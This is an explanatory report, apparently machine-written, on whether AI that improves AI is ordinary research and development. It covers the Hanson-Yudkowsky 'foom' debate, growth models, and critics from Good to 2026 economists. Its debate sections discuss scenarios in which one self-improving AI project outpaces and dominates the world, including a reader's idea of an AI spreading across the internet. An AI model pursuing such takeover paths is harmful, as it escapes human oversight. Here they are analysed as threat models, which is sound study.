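# The argument that recursive self-improvement is ordinary research and development

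## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which artificial intelligence (AI) helps to make more capable AI, which can then do the same. It ranges from a program that helps its developers write a better program to a machine that designs its own successor with no human help. Since the 1960s some writers have expected this feedback to set off a rapid rise in machine intelligence, called an "intelligence explosion". Gradualists, among them the economist Robin Hanson, expected advanced AI to come from many improvements spread over many organisations. They answered that firms and whole economies have always used their products to make better products, so AI that improves AI would be a familiar kind of research and development.

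The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to the British mathematician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion that would leave human intelligence far behind, and that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make.

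This argument shows that a machine that outdoes people at every intellectual task can design a better machine than they can, but not that the improvements will accelerate or even add up to much. If each improvement is half the size of the one before, the improvements never stop, but together they amount to only twice the first. In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers stated the missing premise, which he called the proportionality thesis: increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The economist Cunningham (2026) quotes his passage along with Good's in *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, object to Good's "unquestionably" on the same ground. In their models, the explosion may not happen if ideas become harder to find or if some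 scarce input blocks the loop.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky popularized the phrase "recursive self-improvement" and may also have coined it. In 2007 he used it to describe a "seed AI", a program built to understand and modify itself. In a December 2008 blog post, he defined it as "an AI rewriting its own cognitive algorithms", meaning the procedures it uses to think. The post was later reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). He meant the definition to be narrow, and excluded the people who invented farming or science because they did not change how their own brains worked.

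### What people mean by it now

The term has since taken on several meanings. According to a short research note by two researchers at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, everyone who speaks of RSI means some feedback from the capabilities of models to the improvement of models. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy and Elon Musk count any such feedback as RSI. Other writers require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential. The AI company Anthropic requires full autonomy. In its *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark define RSI as an AI system designing and developing its own successor without people, and they add that "we are not there yet".

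Whether recursive self-improvement (RSI) is already happening can depend on how it is defined. In May 2026, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Anthropic saw signs of AI speeding up AI research, and called this process recursive self-improvement. By that definition RSI was under way in May, while by another it had not arrived in June, though the laboratories had not regressed in between. Clark soon distinguished a "maximalist" version, in which an AI designs its successor alone, from a "prosaic" one, in which the productivity of the laboratories compounds. When he told Axios that the chance of a model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 was above 60%, he was forecasting something close to the maximalist version.

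*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 technical papers from 2024 to 2026 and found that labels such as "self-refine", "self-play" and "self-evolve" are applied to systems with fundamentally different aims. Some of these systems only revise their own outputs, while others conduct AI research.

Cunningham and colleagues gave up on RSI as a technical term and split it into parts:

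| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Feedback loop | The outputs of a system today become its inputs tomorrow. Most technologies arguably have this property, and AI has had it for a long time. |
| R&D automatability | AI can make technological improvements by itself, at least equal to those of human researchers and at equal cost. Firms might still employ the humans. |
| Self-sustaining acceleration | AI systems are enough to make progress in AI capabilities speed up while outside inputs, such as staff and chips, do not grow. |
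| Intelligence explosion | AI capabilities go to infinity in finite time. |

(Most writers use "intelligence explosion" more loosely, for any rapid and self-feeding rise in AI capabilities, and the looser sense is the more useful one, since nothing physical becomes infinite.)

Full automation of research and accelerating progress can each occur without the other, though people often treat one as proof of the other. A laboratory might replace every researcher with software and still make slower progress, because good ideas were running out faster than the software improved. Progress might also accelerate at a laboratory that kept the same thousand people for a decade, because their tools kept getting better.

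From here on, this report uses RSI in the broad sense, in which AI capabilities feed back into making more capable AI, whether or not humans still take part. Whether an AI that rewrites itself is a new kind of thing is an empirical question, and a definition shouldn't settle it in advance, though Yudkowsky would probably object that the broad sense blurs the difference he cared about. RSI in this sense is plainly happening, and people still dispute how strong the feedback is and who benefits.

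### How developers make an AI model

A modern AI model is a neural network, a mathematical function with very many adjustable values. Developers run it on huge amounts of text and other data, and a training procedure adjusts the values until the model predicts the data well. Further training rewards the model for helpful answers and correctly solved tasks. Anthropic divides this work into engineering and research. Engineers write the code, set up the infrastructure and oversee the training. Researchers decide which experiments to run, interpret the results and choose what to try next.

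Models improve partly because developers spend more computation on them and partly because the methods get better. Algorithmic efficiency, written A, measures the methods. It is the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given level of capability, so a technique that halves that computation doubles A. As a simple gauge, Cunningham and colleagues use the time needed to train a model that matches GPT-2, a language model from 2019. That time fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or roughly 2.5-fold a year. GPT-2 is weak by current standards, and the estimates they collect for the whole process of making a model are higher, from 3.5-fold to 10-fold a year.

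Computing power, or compute, has three uses in this work. Training compute goes into the final run that produces a model. Experimental compute goes into the trial runs researchers use to test ideas. Inference compute, written K, runs finished models, including those that write code or analyse results for the developers. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final runs took 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and experiments took the other 90%. They found no public figures for the share of research spending that goes to inference. That share is evidently rising, since OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

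The loop starts when researchers find a better method, which raises A. The same amount of training compute then yields a model with greater capabilities (C). Copies of that model, running on inference compute, help the human researchers (L, for labor) find the next method, which they check with experimental compute, and A rises again.

The outside inputs have been growing fast. Training compute has increased four- to fivefold a year since 2010, and staff at the leading laboratories roughly doubled or tripled each year between 2023 and 2025. One would expect that much extra hardware and labor to produce rapid progress even if AI contributed nothing to its own development. The definition of self-sustaining acceleration therefore holds the outside inputs fixed.

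### When does feedback accelerate growth?

A short formula separates feedback that fades from feedback that runs away:

dA/dt = cA^p

The left side is how much efficiency grows per unit of time. The constant c stands for the outside inputs, and p for the strength of the feedback. Economists call p an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by 1% and the others stay fixed. If p is 0.5, then 1% more efficiency makes the yearly improvement 0.5% larger.

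The growth rate is the yearly improvement divided by the level already reached, so it equals cA^(p−1). Everything depends on whether that exponent, p − 1, is negative, zero or positive. Take a case in which A grows by 10% a year at the start:

| Feedback strength | Growth rate at the start | After A doubles | After A doubles again |
|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.5 | 10% | 7.1% | 5% |
| p = 1 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
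| p = 1.5 | 10% | 14.1% | 20% |

When p is below 1, the growth rate gradually falls toward zero. When p is exactly 1, growth is exponential, like a bank deposit at a fixed rate of interest. When p is above 1, the growth rate keeps rising, which is self-sustaining acceleration. At p = 0.5, the first doubling takes 8.3 years and the second takes 11.7. At p = 1.5, the first takes 5.9 years, the second 4.1 and the third 2.9, and the formula gives infinity after 20 years.

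No real process follows the formula that far, because p doesn't stay constant. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of software that already runs at 50% of its maximum efficiency, which can become at most twice as efficient, however clever the AI that works on it. They expect such ceilings to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls.

Every row of the table includes feedback. Even at p = 0.5, doubling A makes each year's improvement about 41% larger, and the growth rate falls only because A itself has grown by more than that. People who point out that technologies have always contributed to their own improvement are therefore claiming that p is greater than zero, while a prediction of an explosion requires p to be greater than one. Both claims can be true, and the first is not evidence against the second.

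### The debate of 2008

The best-known argument about this took place in late 2008, in a long series of posts on the blog *Overcoming Bias*, between Hanson, of George Mason University, and Yudkowsky, who worked at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. The institute published the posts as a book in 2013, with the transcript of a live rematch held in 2011. The two men agreed that machine intelligence would more likely than not appear within a century, that its impact would be almost unprecedented, and that somebody should be working on how to make it "friendly". They disagreed about the likelihood of a local explosion, or "foom", in which one project quickly goes from minor to more powerful than the rest of the world. Hanson put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would do this suddenly and without warning at less than 1%, and he thought Yudkowsky put it at over 10%. If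 one machine is going to overtake everybody else, its goals matter more than almost anything, and its builders have to get them right beforehand, because it won't have to reckon with other projects as it would if many advanced together.

Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed partly about whether the feedback in recursive self-improvement is new in kind. Yudkowsky held that an AI working on its own algorithms closes a feedback loop that had been open throughout history. Hanson replied that one can describe almost any novelty either as completely new or as another example of something familiar, and that the task is to find the description that predicts best.

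Hanson and Yudkowsky also disagreed about whether a single project could keep the gains to itself. Yudkowsky observed that most critics of foom doubted it would be fast, whereas Hanson doubted it would be local. Yudkowsky had a timescale of weeks or hours in mind, but he wrote ten days later that his argument would still hold if a foom lasted two years. When they debated again in 2011, locality had become the official topic. The motion was that the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate a larger fraction of the world than the pioneers of farming and industry had done.

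Answering one of these questions does not settle the other. Even an unprecedented kind of feedback might spread through the world economy within months if laboratories sold their tools and lost staff to one another, and an ordinary kind might stay inside one company if it kept its methods secret and started far enough ahead. Someone who doubts that the feedback would stay local can also still expect fast growth, since p could exceed 1 for the whole world without any single project getting far ahead of the others.

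## Why did gradualists call it ordinary research?

Hanson opened the debate with an imaginary company in "Fund UberTool?", the first post in Hanson and Yudkowsky's book. He observed that the firms that make tools also use tools. He said that one type of tool "aids" another when people use the first to improve the second. Aid can run in a circle, so that A aids B, B aids C, and C aids A. These circles contribute to economic growth, and when a circle is short and the aid is strong, its tools may improve together very quickly. Hanson called this a "storm" of mutual improvement. Storms usually run out soon, and he counted no more than three in human history whose impact was large and lasting enough to substantially change the growth rate of the world economy. He seems to have meant the rise of humans, farming and industry, which he used as examples three days later.

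In Hanson's example, UberTool Corp asks a venture capitalist to fund its work on a set of tools that help improve one another. It may sell a few minor patents, but it will keep the main improvements to itself and use them to make its own tool developers more productive. Once its costs are low enough, it plans to enter most industries suddenly and dominate them. Hanson granted that even a tiny chance of such a large payoff might justify the investment, but he asked what would convince an investor that the company had even that chance. The story of an AI that improves itself in a laboratory and then takes over the world follows the same pattern, and in a later post he asked why it was reasonable if the UberTool plan was not.

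In *A Few Background Posts by Robin Hanson*, a later discussion of these posts on the forum LessWrong, one reader gave an economic reason why UberTool would fail. A firm can spend its profits on growing or on becoming more productive. Finding a new way to raise productivity costs the same for a firm of ten people as for one of ten thousand, but the larger firm gains far more from it. UberTool spends nearly everything on productivity while it is still too small to gain much from it. The reader thought an AI might avoid this problem in two ways. It could spread across the internet, growing while it became more productive. And because no humans take part in its work, there might be easy improvements that ordinary firms have had no reason to look for.

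### The case of Douglas Engelbart

Hanson also gave a real example, the American computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart, who came closer than anyone else Hanson knew of to carrying out an UberTool plan. In a 1962 paper, Engelbart proposed using computers to build a rapidly improving set of tools for thinking. He then led a skilled team that built such tools, partly to help build better ones. In 1968 he showed the results to about a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. The demonstration included hypertext, video conferencing and the first computer mouse seen in public. Computers were the most powerful invention of his century, and soon after they appeared Engelbart understood that computer tools were unusually good at improving one another. He also knew in detail what those tools would look like.

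If a head start in self-improving tools could make a small group dominant, Hanson argued, this group should have had a decent shot. But Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and his team dispersed. His ideas lived on in other people's products, and the team itself displaced almost nobody. (Hanson was careful to add that Engelbart had never talked of taking over the world.)

Hanson wrote that besides key ideas, most tools need "thousands of small insights", which usually accumulate from a large community of people who build and use them. He did not think Engelbart had missed a key idea, and he doubted that travelling forward in time to see a demonstration of modern software would have helped him much. A team can have the right plan for a word processor decades early and still lack the many small corrections that come from millions of people using one.

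One case can't establish a general law, and a team that loses its funding will disperse whether or not its tools are improving. Hanson's account of the years before the money ran out is more telling, because the tools do not seem to have made the team radically productive even at improving the tools, which was the task they should have helped with most. Yudkowsky attributed this to insufficient recursion, since better tools did not improve the brains of the people using them.

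### Why many loops add up to steady growth

By December 2008 Hanson was complaining that people kept asking him to return to the core of Yudkowsky's argument and that he could not find much there. In "What Core Argument?" he guessed that an AI would have to grow by more than twenty orders of magnitude, or about sixty doublings, to go from unimportant to world-dominating. He understood Yudkowsky to think this could happen within roughly a week, or about one doubling every three hours. Hanson was measuring total capacity to get things done, as economists measure output. The world has on the order of ten billion people, so a system that can overpower them all needs about ten orders of magnitude more capacity than one person, and it presumably starts with much less than one person has.

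Yudkowsky answered that twenty orders of magnitude in a week did not sound right to him either. He expected some years of work to bring an AI to a critical point, then two to six orders of magnitude of improvement before it had advanced nanotechnology, and more after that. Hanson's figure therefore overstates the speed Yudkowsky needed, but his objection to the mathematics does not depend on it. Hanson wrote that dozens of factors grow together in a real economy, many of them speeding one another up. The result is usually exponential growth, with rare jumps to a faster rate. Anyone who picks two factors that speed each other up and leaves out everything else, including diminishing returns, can produce a formula that goes to infinity. For a real explosion, the loop would have to be much stronger than all the effects that damp it.

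Hanson's best argument for calling the feedback familiar was that such loops are everywhere and have so far been compatible with fairly steady growth, so pointing to one more proves little. He did not deny that this loop exists. But his argument relies on past cases, and his own list of them includes three exceptions.

### Cities, "betterness" and modules

Hanson also doubted that a single breakthrough could make a mind better at everything. People who expect one project to race ahead usually imagine such a breakthrough, a theory of intelligence that would also make the mind better at finding more theory. Hanson mocked this idea in "Is the City-ularity Near?", a 2010 post reprinted in the debate book. He noted that the land under New York and its surroundings was worth $5.5 trillion in 2002, mostly because of how people there had organised themselves. The area equals a square about 52 miles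 on a side, and the Earth has some 72,000 such squares. A deep mathematical theory of cities would let its owner build a better New York on any of them, use the profits to improve the theory, and eventually conquer everyone else. Nobody worries about this, because nobody believes that such a theory exists. Hanson thought that minds, like cities, work well when a great many details are right, and that these details depend on one another so intricately that a complete redesign would probably fail.

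The second parody, *The Betterness Explosion*, appeared on *Overcoming Bias* in June 2011. It features a person who discovers a grand theory of "betterness", uses it to become better at everything, including betterness theory, and soon rules the world. Hanson complained that people who fear an intelligence explosion use "intelligence" to mean little more than mental betterness. He argued that an intelligent person or company has many useful capabilities, and that there is generally no quick way to improve them all. He allowed an exception for cases where something has been holding back many abilities at once, such as a drug that leaves a person barely able to think, because removing it improves them all. He didn't rule out a general theory of intelligence, but he wanted a clearer sign that one existed before he took the fear especially seriously.

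He set out the positive view behind the jokes in "I Still Don't Get Foom", a 2014 *Overcoming Bias* post he wrote after reading the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence*. He wrote that intelligence is the ability to do mental tasks, averaged over many tasks. Brains and computers both do such tasks by combining modules, parts that each do a narrower job well. Evolution has filled the human brain with useful modules, and programmers have slowly built up libraries of software modules.

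Hanson argued that intelligence need not be a single thing even though people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, because independent modules would produce the same pattern. If a brain has 100 modules and each task uses 50 of them at random, any two tasks will share about 25. A person whose shared modules are good will tend to score well on both tasks, even though the brain has no single quantity called intelligence.

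If a broadly capable system needs thousands of good modules, a much better one needs much better versions of about that many. Hanson thought this was far more innovation than a project the size of the first nuclear weapons or rocket projects could produce. He asked what would let one small project innovate faster than the rest of the world combined, which is already trying as hard as it can. Feedback alone would not be enough if it worked nearly as strongly outside the project as inside. If better software makes every programmer in the world three times as productive, a project with a thousandth of the programmers still does a thousandth of the work.

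Hanson compared believers in a local explosion to someone in the year 1000 who has heard that "industry" is coming, that it will be powerful and that it involves iron and coal. That person might picture a blacksmith who forges an industry by himself and uses it to make the whole town submit. Industry turned out to need thousands of inventions in thousands of places. He made an exception for emulations, which are software copies of particular human brains. An emulation that almost works is of little use, so a sudden gain is plausible when the last part starts working.

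Much of the gradualists' argument depends on a judgement about architecture, the overall design of an AI system. Hanson had been an AI researcher for nine years, until about 1994, and had never seen one reasonable architecture do hugely better than another. His book *The Age of Em*, which Muehlhauser quotes at length in *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (2016), lists fifteen reasons against a local explosion. Several extend this observation. Hanson wrote that high-level architecture had mattered only modestly in sixty years of AI research, and that progress in algorithms seemed to follow progress in hardware. Other reasons concern human evolution. Humans seem to have beaten other primates mainly by sharing culture, which may need only a small difference in the brain once some threshold is passed. One reader complained that the works Hanson cites support much weaker claims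 than he makes. Muehlhauser agreed, though he counts Hanson among the best-informed critics of the idea.

### Hall's scientists and Naam's chip makers

Some readers of *Overcoming Bias* shared Hanson's view and told Yudkowsky that his supposedly new loop was old. One pointed out that animals had long used their brains to choose mates, so each generation of brains helped shape the next, and that the computer industry had been improving itself for decades.

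J. Storrs Hall, a computer scientist who also worked on nanotechnology, had reached a similar position before the debate began. AI researchers had by then spent half a century trying to build programs that improve themselves. Even the most promising, such as Eurisko, a program that looked for better rules of thumb, had stopped making progress, and many researchers had come to call the hope the "bootstrap fallacy". In *Self-improving AI*, Hall (2007) rejected that conclusion because he thought the scientific community was already a self-improving system with no visible upper limit. Individual scientists have limited memories, get set in their ways and die, but the community keeps learning, and science and technology have historically improved themselves along an exponential curve.

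Hall asked what a machine would need in order to do what science does. He argued that unlimited feedback would require a community of AI systems at the level of research scientists, not just human-level AI, so he expected any takeoff to be slower than people feared. The Daily Omnivore's *Recursive Self-improvement* (2015) also quotes his remark that many of the usual stories of an overnight takeoff are circular, because they seem to assume "hyperhuman capabilities at the starting point" of the process that is supposed to produce them.

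Hall's paper gives stronger support to the claim that the feedback is familiar than to the claim that the feedback can't be local. He wrote that anyone who can build a machine with human-level intelligence can build one that emulates the scientific community. The large community that Engelbart lacked might then be software in one company's data center. Hall also expected a slow start, partly because he thought the first human-level AIs would be "secretaries and truck drivers, not programmers". But programming was one of the first skilled jobs that AI did well.

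In a 2016 comment on Muehlhauser's page, Hall described a more mundane loop, involving investors as well as machines, that he expected to come first. Once AI visibly worked, money and talent would pour into the field, which would bring faster results and then more money. He compared this to aviation, which hardly anybody invested in before 1910. It boomed quickly after the Wright brothers' demonstrations in Paris, and by the end of the 1920s Pan American was flying scheduled international routes. He thought something similar was already happening in AI.

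The novelist Ramez Naam used the chip maker Intel as an example in two essays he wrote in February 2014 as a guest on the blog of another novelist, Charles Stross. A company of Intel's size is in some sense already a greater-than-human intelligence, and its engineers design new chips on computers that run on its older ones. The chip industry had worked this way for decades, and the result was steady exponential progress. SelfAwarePatterns' *Are we headed for a Singularity?* (2014) also discusses the example. Hertling (2014) set out to rebut Naam's essays in *The singularity is still closer than it appears*, but called them excellent.

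Naam also argued mathematically that designing a mind gets harder faster than the mind gets smarter. Gwern quotes the argument at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI* in order to attack it. Suppose a human team with a research ability of 1 can build an AI with an ability of 2, and that difficulty grows with the square of ability, so that a mind of ability 2 is four times as hard to design as a mind of ability 1. The AI can do twice as much work as the team did, so it can manage a difficulty of 8 where the team managed 4, and its successor has an ability of √8, or about 2.8. The next ones reach 3.4 and 3.7, and the series approaches 4 but never reaches it. One of Naam's readers tried several such assumptions in a spreadsheet, and almost every one in which difficulty rose faster than ability produced a curve that levelled off.

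(In the first essay Naam had claimed more: that under squared difficulty, an AI twice as intelligent as its makers could design only a successor 70% as intelligent as itself. That can't be right, since the AI could at worst repeat what its less intelligent makers had done.)

The ceiling at 4 depends on each mind working for a fixed time and then starting afresh. If each mind builds on its predecessors' work and difficulty rises with the square of ability, ability grows by equal steps with no ceiling. This is the case p = 0 in dA/dt = cA^p, with A now standing for research ability. For p to be greater than 1, difficulty would have to rise less than in proportion to ability. Naam was therefore right that there is no runaway under his assumption, but he had little evidence for the assumption. He took it from computational chemistry, where exact calculations become hopelessly slow for large molecules.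 Gwern objects that people rarely need exact solutions to the worst cases, and that a capable AI would not be limited to a fixed amount of computing power. Naam had used protein folding as an example of a very hard problem, and Gwern's note on that example cites AlphaFold 2, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins without solving the exact problem.

### The argument in numbered steps

None of these writers set out the whole argument in order. The version pieced together from their texts has six premises and two conclusions, which need different evidence.

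| Premise | Supports | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tools, firms and sciences have long helped to improve themselves. | Familiar kind | Proof that the old loops left out something essential that AI includes, such as changes to the mind that does the improving |
| 2. Such loops usually fade or settle into steady growth, because other factors damp them. | Familiar kind | A loop in AI research that keeps accelerating while staff and chips stay fixed |
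| 3. Intelligence is a bundle of many abilities that rest on many separate modules. | Not local | One change of design that greatly improves performance on many unrelated tasks |
| 4. Useful improvements consist mostly of many small insights. | Not local | A few discoveries that account for most of a large gain in capability |
| 5. Only a large community of builders and users can supply those insights. | Not local | A small, closed project that keeps up with the rest of the world for years, perhaps with AI systems as its community |
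| 6. Feedback works about as strongly outside the leading project as inside it. | Not local | A project whose private AI speeds up its own research far more than the AI on the market speeds up its rivals' |

Premises 1 and 2 support the first conclusion, that AI which improves AI is a familiar kind of research and development. The other four premises support the second, that no single project will use the feedback to outpace the rest of the world. A measured loop with p above 1 would refute premise 2 but would not affect the second conclusion.

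The first conclusion does not rule out dramatic change. Premise 2 includes the word "usually" because Hanson counted up to three events that changed the growth of the whole world, and a fourth would still be of a familiar kind. He accepted in 2014 that smarter machines may greatly increase economic growth. "Ordinary research" in his sense can therefore include something on the scale of the Industrial Revolution.

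Premise 5 looks like the weakest. Hanson drew it from a world in which only people have insights, so a project that needed thousands of insights also needed thousands of people, most of whom worked for somebody else. If AI systems supplied the small insights in bulk, the conclusion could still fail even if premise 4 were entirely true.

### What Hanson has said since

Hanson has returned to the subject several times without changing his mind. In September 2019, in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he focused mainly on whether progress is "lumpy", meaning that it arrives in a few large pieces. He argued that innovation in general is not lumpy. The most-cited papers in any academic field receive only a small part of all its citations, and the best locomotives since about 1800 improved fairly smoothly, with the biggest jumps making up a small fraction of the total improvement. He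 accepted that AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the best human players of Go, was a lump, but he thought it was no larger than others in the previous seventy years of computing. He said his view would shift if he saw examples of single innovations that made a big difference to a system's performance, and in particular evidence of important architectural differences between the brains of humans and those of other primates.

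In the same interview, he estimated that human-level AI was at least a century away. The argument about feedback does not depend on that estimate, because someone could expect such AI within a few years and still accept all six premises.

By 2022, large AI models were impressive enough that some people urged him to reconsider. He replied in *Foom Update*, also on *Overcoming Bias*. He conceded that the new systems performed well on an impressively wide range of tasks, using relatively simple architectures and very large amounts of data. But they had done "basically zero self-reflection or self-improvement", and the best were not much better than the second and third best. He took this small gap as weak evidence against a future in which one system is vastly ahead.

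The remark about self-improvement quickly became outdated, given how fast OpenAI's internal use of AI for coding has grown. His concession about breadth matters more for premise 3. It would be surprising for a single simple design to learn to translate, write programs and answer medical questions if each ability needed its own separately invented module. Hanson could answer that the modules still exist and that training now builds them from text in which millions of people have recorded their small insights. That answer would preserve the module view, but it would also mean that a project can acquire thousands of modules at once, which he had thought too much for any single project to produce.

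In a March 2023 podcast with Hanania, *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, Hanson argued that, given the history of the world, people should start from a very low probability that any system will suddenly improve itself to the point of destroying humanity. He said that firms are already "superintelligences" and that they improve only slowly.

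## What did critics of the argument say was different?

In "Recursive Self-Improvement", a chapter of Hanson and Yudkowsky's book, Yudkowsky argued that self-improving AI would differ from firms and sciences because it could improve the intelligence doing the work. People have improved their tools, knowledge and research methods, he argued, but have always worked with the same kind of brain. To readers who said this feedback loop of self-improvement was nothing new, he replied that it might turn out to behave like earlier ones, but that people had to admit it was different before they could argue about that.

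### Five levels of improvement

Yudkowsky sorted the causes of progress into five levels.

| Level | In human history | In an AI that can rewrite itself |
|---|---|---|
| Metacognitive: whatever builds the mind | Natural selection | Programmers at first, later the AI |
| Cognitive: the hidden procedures of thought | Brain circuitry, roughly constant for ten thousand years | Algorithms that the AI can change |
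| Metaknowledge: how to make discoveries | Science, mathematics, professional specialization | The same |
| Knowledge | How gravity works | The same |
| Object level: particular problems | Building a bridge | Building a bridge, or a better memory for itself |

Suppose someone asks an AI to write a better procedure for storing and retrieving memories. This is an ordinary problem for the AI, like writing a chess program. But if the AI keeps its own memories with the old procedure, it can install the new one in itself and approach the next problem with a better mind. Its ordinary work can then improve the design of its mind, which natural selection did for humans.

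Yudkowsky thought history showed how much progress is possible when whatever drives it stays roughly the same. Natural selection acted on brains with roughly constant force for hundreds of millions of years, and brains improved at a steady or slightly rising pace. Human brains then stayed about the same while people used them to build knowledge, which grew exponentially or a little faster. From these results, he reasoned that a force that improves along with its product should achieve far more.

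The claim about knowledge is weaker than his argument required. In a postscript to the chapter, he admitted that it was too simple, since he wasn't sure humanity had learned as much since 1938 as in all earlier history. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) went further and suspected that in many fields exponentially growing investment in science was producing about the same amount of progress each year. He blamed social factors that reduce what each added researcher contributes, and an AI might avoid those. But if the cause is that later discoveries are harder to make, an AI will face the same difficulty.

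Yudkowsky also argued that people underrate the cognitive level because everyone they meet has nearly the same brain. He wrote that one has to look at a chimpanzee to see brain circuitry vary. A human brain is only about three times as large as one would expect in a primate of our size, but the difference in what the two species can do is enormous. When Hanson answered that one can describe almost anything as either new or familiar, Yudkowsky compared him to someone who studies how birds fly and then predicts how they will fly outside the atmosphere. Yudkowsky thought that a description too coarse to include the new feedback loop could not show that the loop made no difference.

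### Loops that died out

In *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a post from the same month, Yudkowsky argued that not every loop counts as strong recursion. He imagined a friend who earns $100,000 a year and spends it all. The friend then buys a $10,000 bond that pays $500 a year, and spends that too. His past earnings now add to his income, which is a loop of a kind, but it only raises his income to $100,500. If he reinvested the interest, it would earn interest of its own. With $100,000 in bonds at 5%, and four-fifths of the interest going back into more bonds, his holdings would grow by 4% a year and double in about 18 years. This changes the equation from y = mt to dy/dt = my, the exponential case (p = 1).

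An optimizing compiler resembles the single bond. It translates source code into efficient machine code, and its developers can run it on its own source code. This may make it 50% faster, but the faster version finds no improvements that the slower one missed, so a second pass gains nothing. Eurisko, the program that looked for better rules of thumb, got a little further. It changed some of its rules for finding rules, and the new ones worked noticeably better and produced a few more changes before the process stopped.

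These two programs are awkward evidence for Yudkowsky because they rewrote themselves and their gains then faded, as a gradualist would expect. He explained that human intelligence had made the programs, that their own abilities were far weaker, and that each had only a few opportunities for improvement. He argued that a sufficiently capable AI would keep finding more. He may be right, but the two failures fit equally well with the view that self-rewriting programs generally run out of easy gains.

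Yudkowsky explained Engelbart's failure in the same way, using k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron leads to in a nuclear chain reaction. The reaction dies away if k is below 1 and grows if k is above 1. In his example, Engelbart might have expected word processing to make writers 20% more productive, but overestimated tenfold how much of their effort went into struggling with the typewriter. The real gain would then be 2%, because the hard part of writing happens in brain circuits that his software couldn't improve. Hanson asked whether Yudkowsky really believed that modern office workers were only 10% more productive than those of 1950, even at making better computer tools. Yudkowsky answered that even a gain of 50% would matter little if it came only once, and that the important thing was how much of it went into making further tools.

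Yudkowsky agreed with Hanson that a firm like UberTool couldn't keep the gains to itself as long as its progress had to pass through thousands of human engineers. A company that creates 1% of the progress it uses, and makes its own staff 50% more productive, speeds up its total progress by only 0.5%, so it can't outpace a world with a thousand times as many brains. He made an exception for a tool that was itself a mind and could take over more and more of the intellectual work the outside world had been doing.

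### The argument over Intel

Years before Naam used Intel as an example, a regular commenter named Tim Tyler repeatedly made the same point about chip engineers. Yudkowsky proposed a test. He asked how much progress would slow down if Intel's engineers in 2008 could use only computers from 1998, and how much it would speed up if they had computers from 2018 in sealed boxes, which they could use but not copy. Moore's Law, in the form he used, has computing power doubling every 18 months. He guessed that the doubling time would change to something like 19 months with the older computers or 17 with the newer ones, which he called a weak loop, and he invited anyone from Intel to correct him.

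In the comments on *Sustained Strong Recursion*, a former Intel engineer named Jed wrote that Intel's progress probably rose almost in proportion to computing power. Engineers relied on simulations, he said, and a cluster of old machines couldn't replace fast new ones because few people could write software for it. He estimated that with computers from ten years in the future, Intel would get through a design cycle hundreds of times faster. He was less sure about the manufacturing processes that limit how many transistors fit on a chip, since these need physical experiments, so to be cautious he assumed they wouldn't speed up at all. Yudkowsky admitted he had not known how much the work depended on simulating physics. Tyler objected that the test changes only Intel's own computers, when Intel also relies on software and components made by people all over the world who use its chips.

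For contrast, Yudkowsky imagined researchers who are themselves software running on the chips they design. If the first doubling of chip speed takes 18 months, the researchers then think twice as fast, so the next takes nine months and the one after that four and a half. The formula gives infinite speed after three years. In dA/dt = cA^p, where A is chip speed, this is p = 2. He didn't think this scenario was realistic, and he considered merely faster minds the dull part of the subject, but the scenario easily passes his test because chips six doublings ahead would speed up progress 64-fold.

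Hanson objected that Yudkowsky seemed to use "recursion" in two senses. Sometimes he seemed to mean any loop in which two things help each other grow, and sometimes a particular change in an equation, from y = F(t) to dy/dt = F(y). If he meant the change in the equation, Hanson asked, how could Engelbart have been "not recursive enough"? Yudkowsky replied that one should compare two versions of a system and ask whether more computing power would have a "tremendous" effect on its progress or only a "fractional" one. Hanson said he didn't know what distinguished the two effects, and that he couldn't see how to apply a definition from a very simple model to realistic ones.

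Hanson was right that Yudkowsky had drawn no line, but one can be drawn. Chips get harder to improve as they get better. Suppose that each doubling of computing power makes the next doubling 10% harder. If nothing else changes, progress accelerates only if each doubling also makes the engineers more than 10% faster. By Yudkowsky's guess, each doubling makes Intel's engineers less than 1% faster. If the engineers ran on their own chips, it would make them 100% faster. The effect of the loop therefore depends on both its strength and how quickly the work gets harder. The difference between Intel and the imaginary researchers is one of degree, as Hanson suspected, but it can still determine whether growth slows or accelerates.

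### Must a closed loop "flatline or FOOM"?

Yudkowsky made a stronger claim about fully closed loops, in which an AI's output becomes the force that improves the AI. He wrote that progress in such a loop should either flatline or blow up. Only an exactly right law of diminishing returns would let it pass through the narrow "keyhole" between these outcomes and rise at a pace people could follow.

The formula from the first section doesn't support this. With p = 0.5 the loop is closed, since A drives its own growth, and A grows quadratically. If A starts at 1 and grows at first by 10% a year, it reaches 4 after 20 years and 36 after a century, when it is still growing by 1.7% a year, so it neither flattens out nor explodes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper published by the research organisation Forethought, gives the general rule that for any exponent between 0 and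 1, growth is faster than linear and slower than exponential. The keyhole is narrow only if growth must be exactly exponential. Even with p = 1.1 and the same starting rate, the formula takes 100 years to reach infinity.

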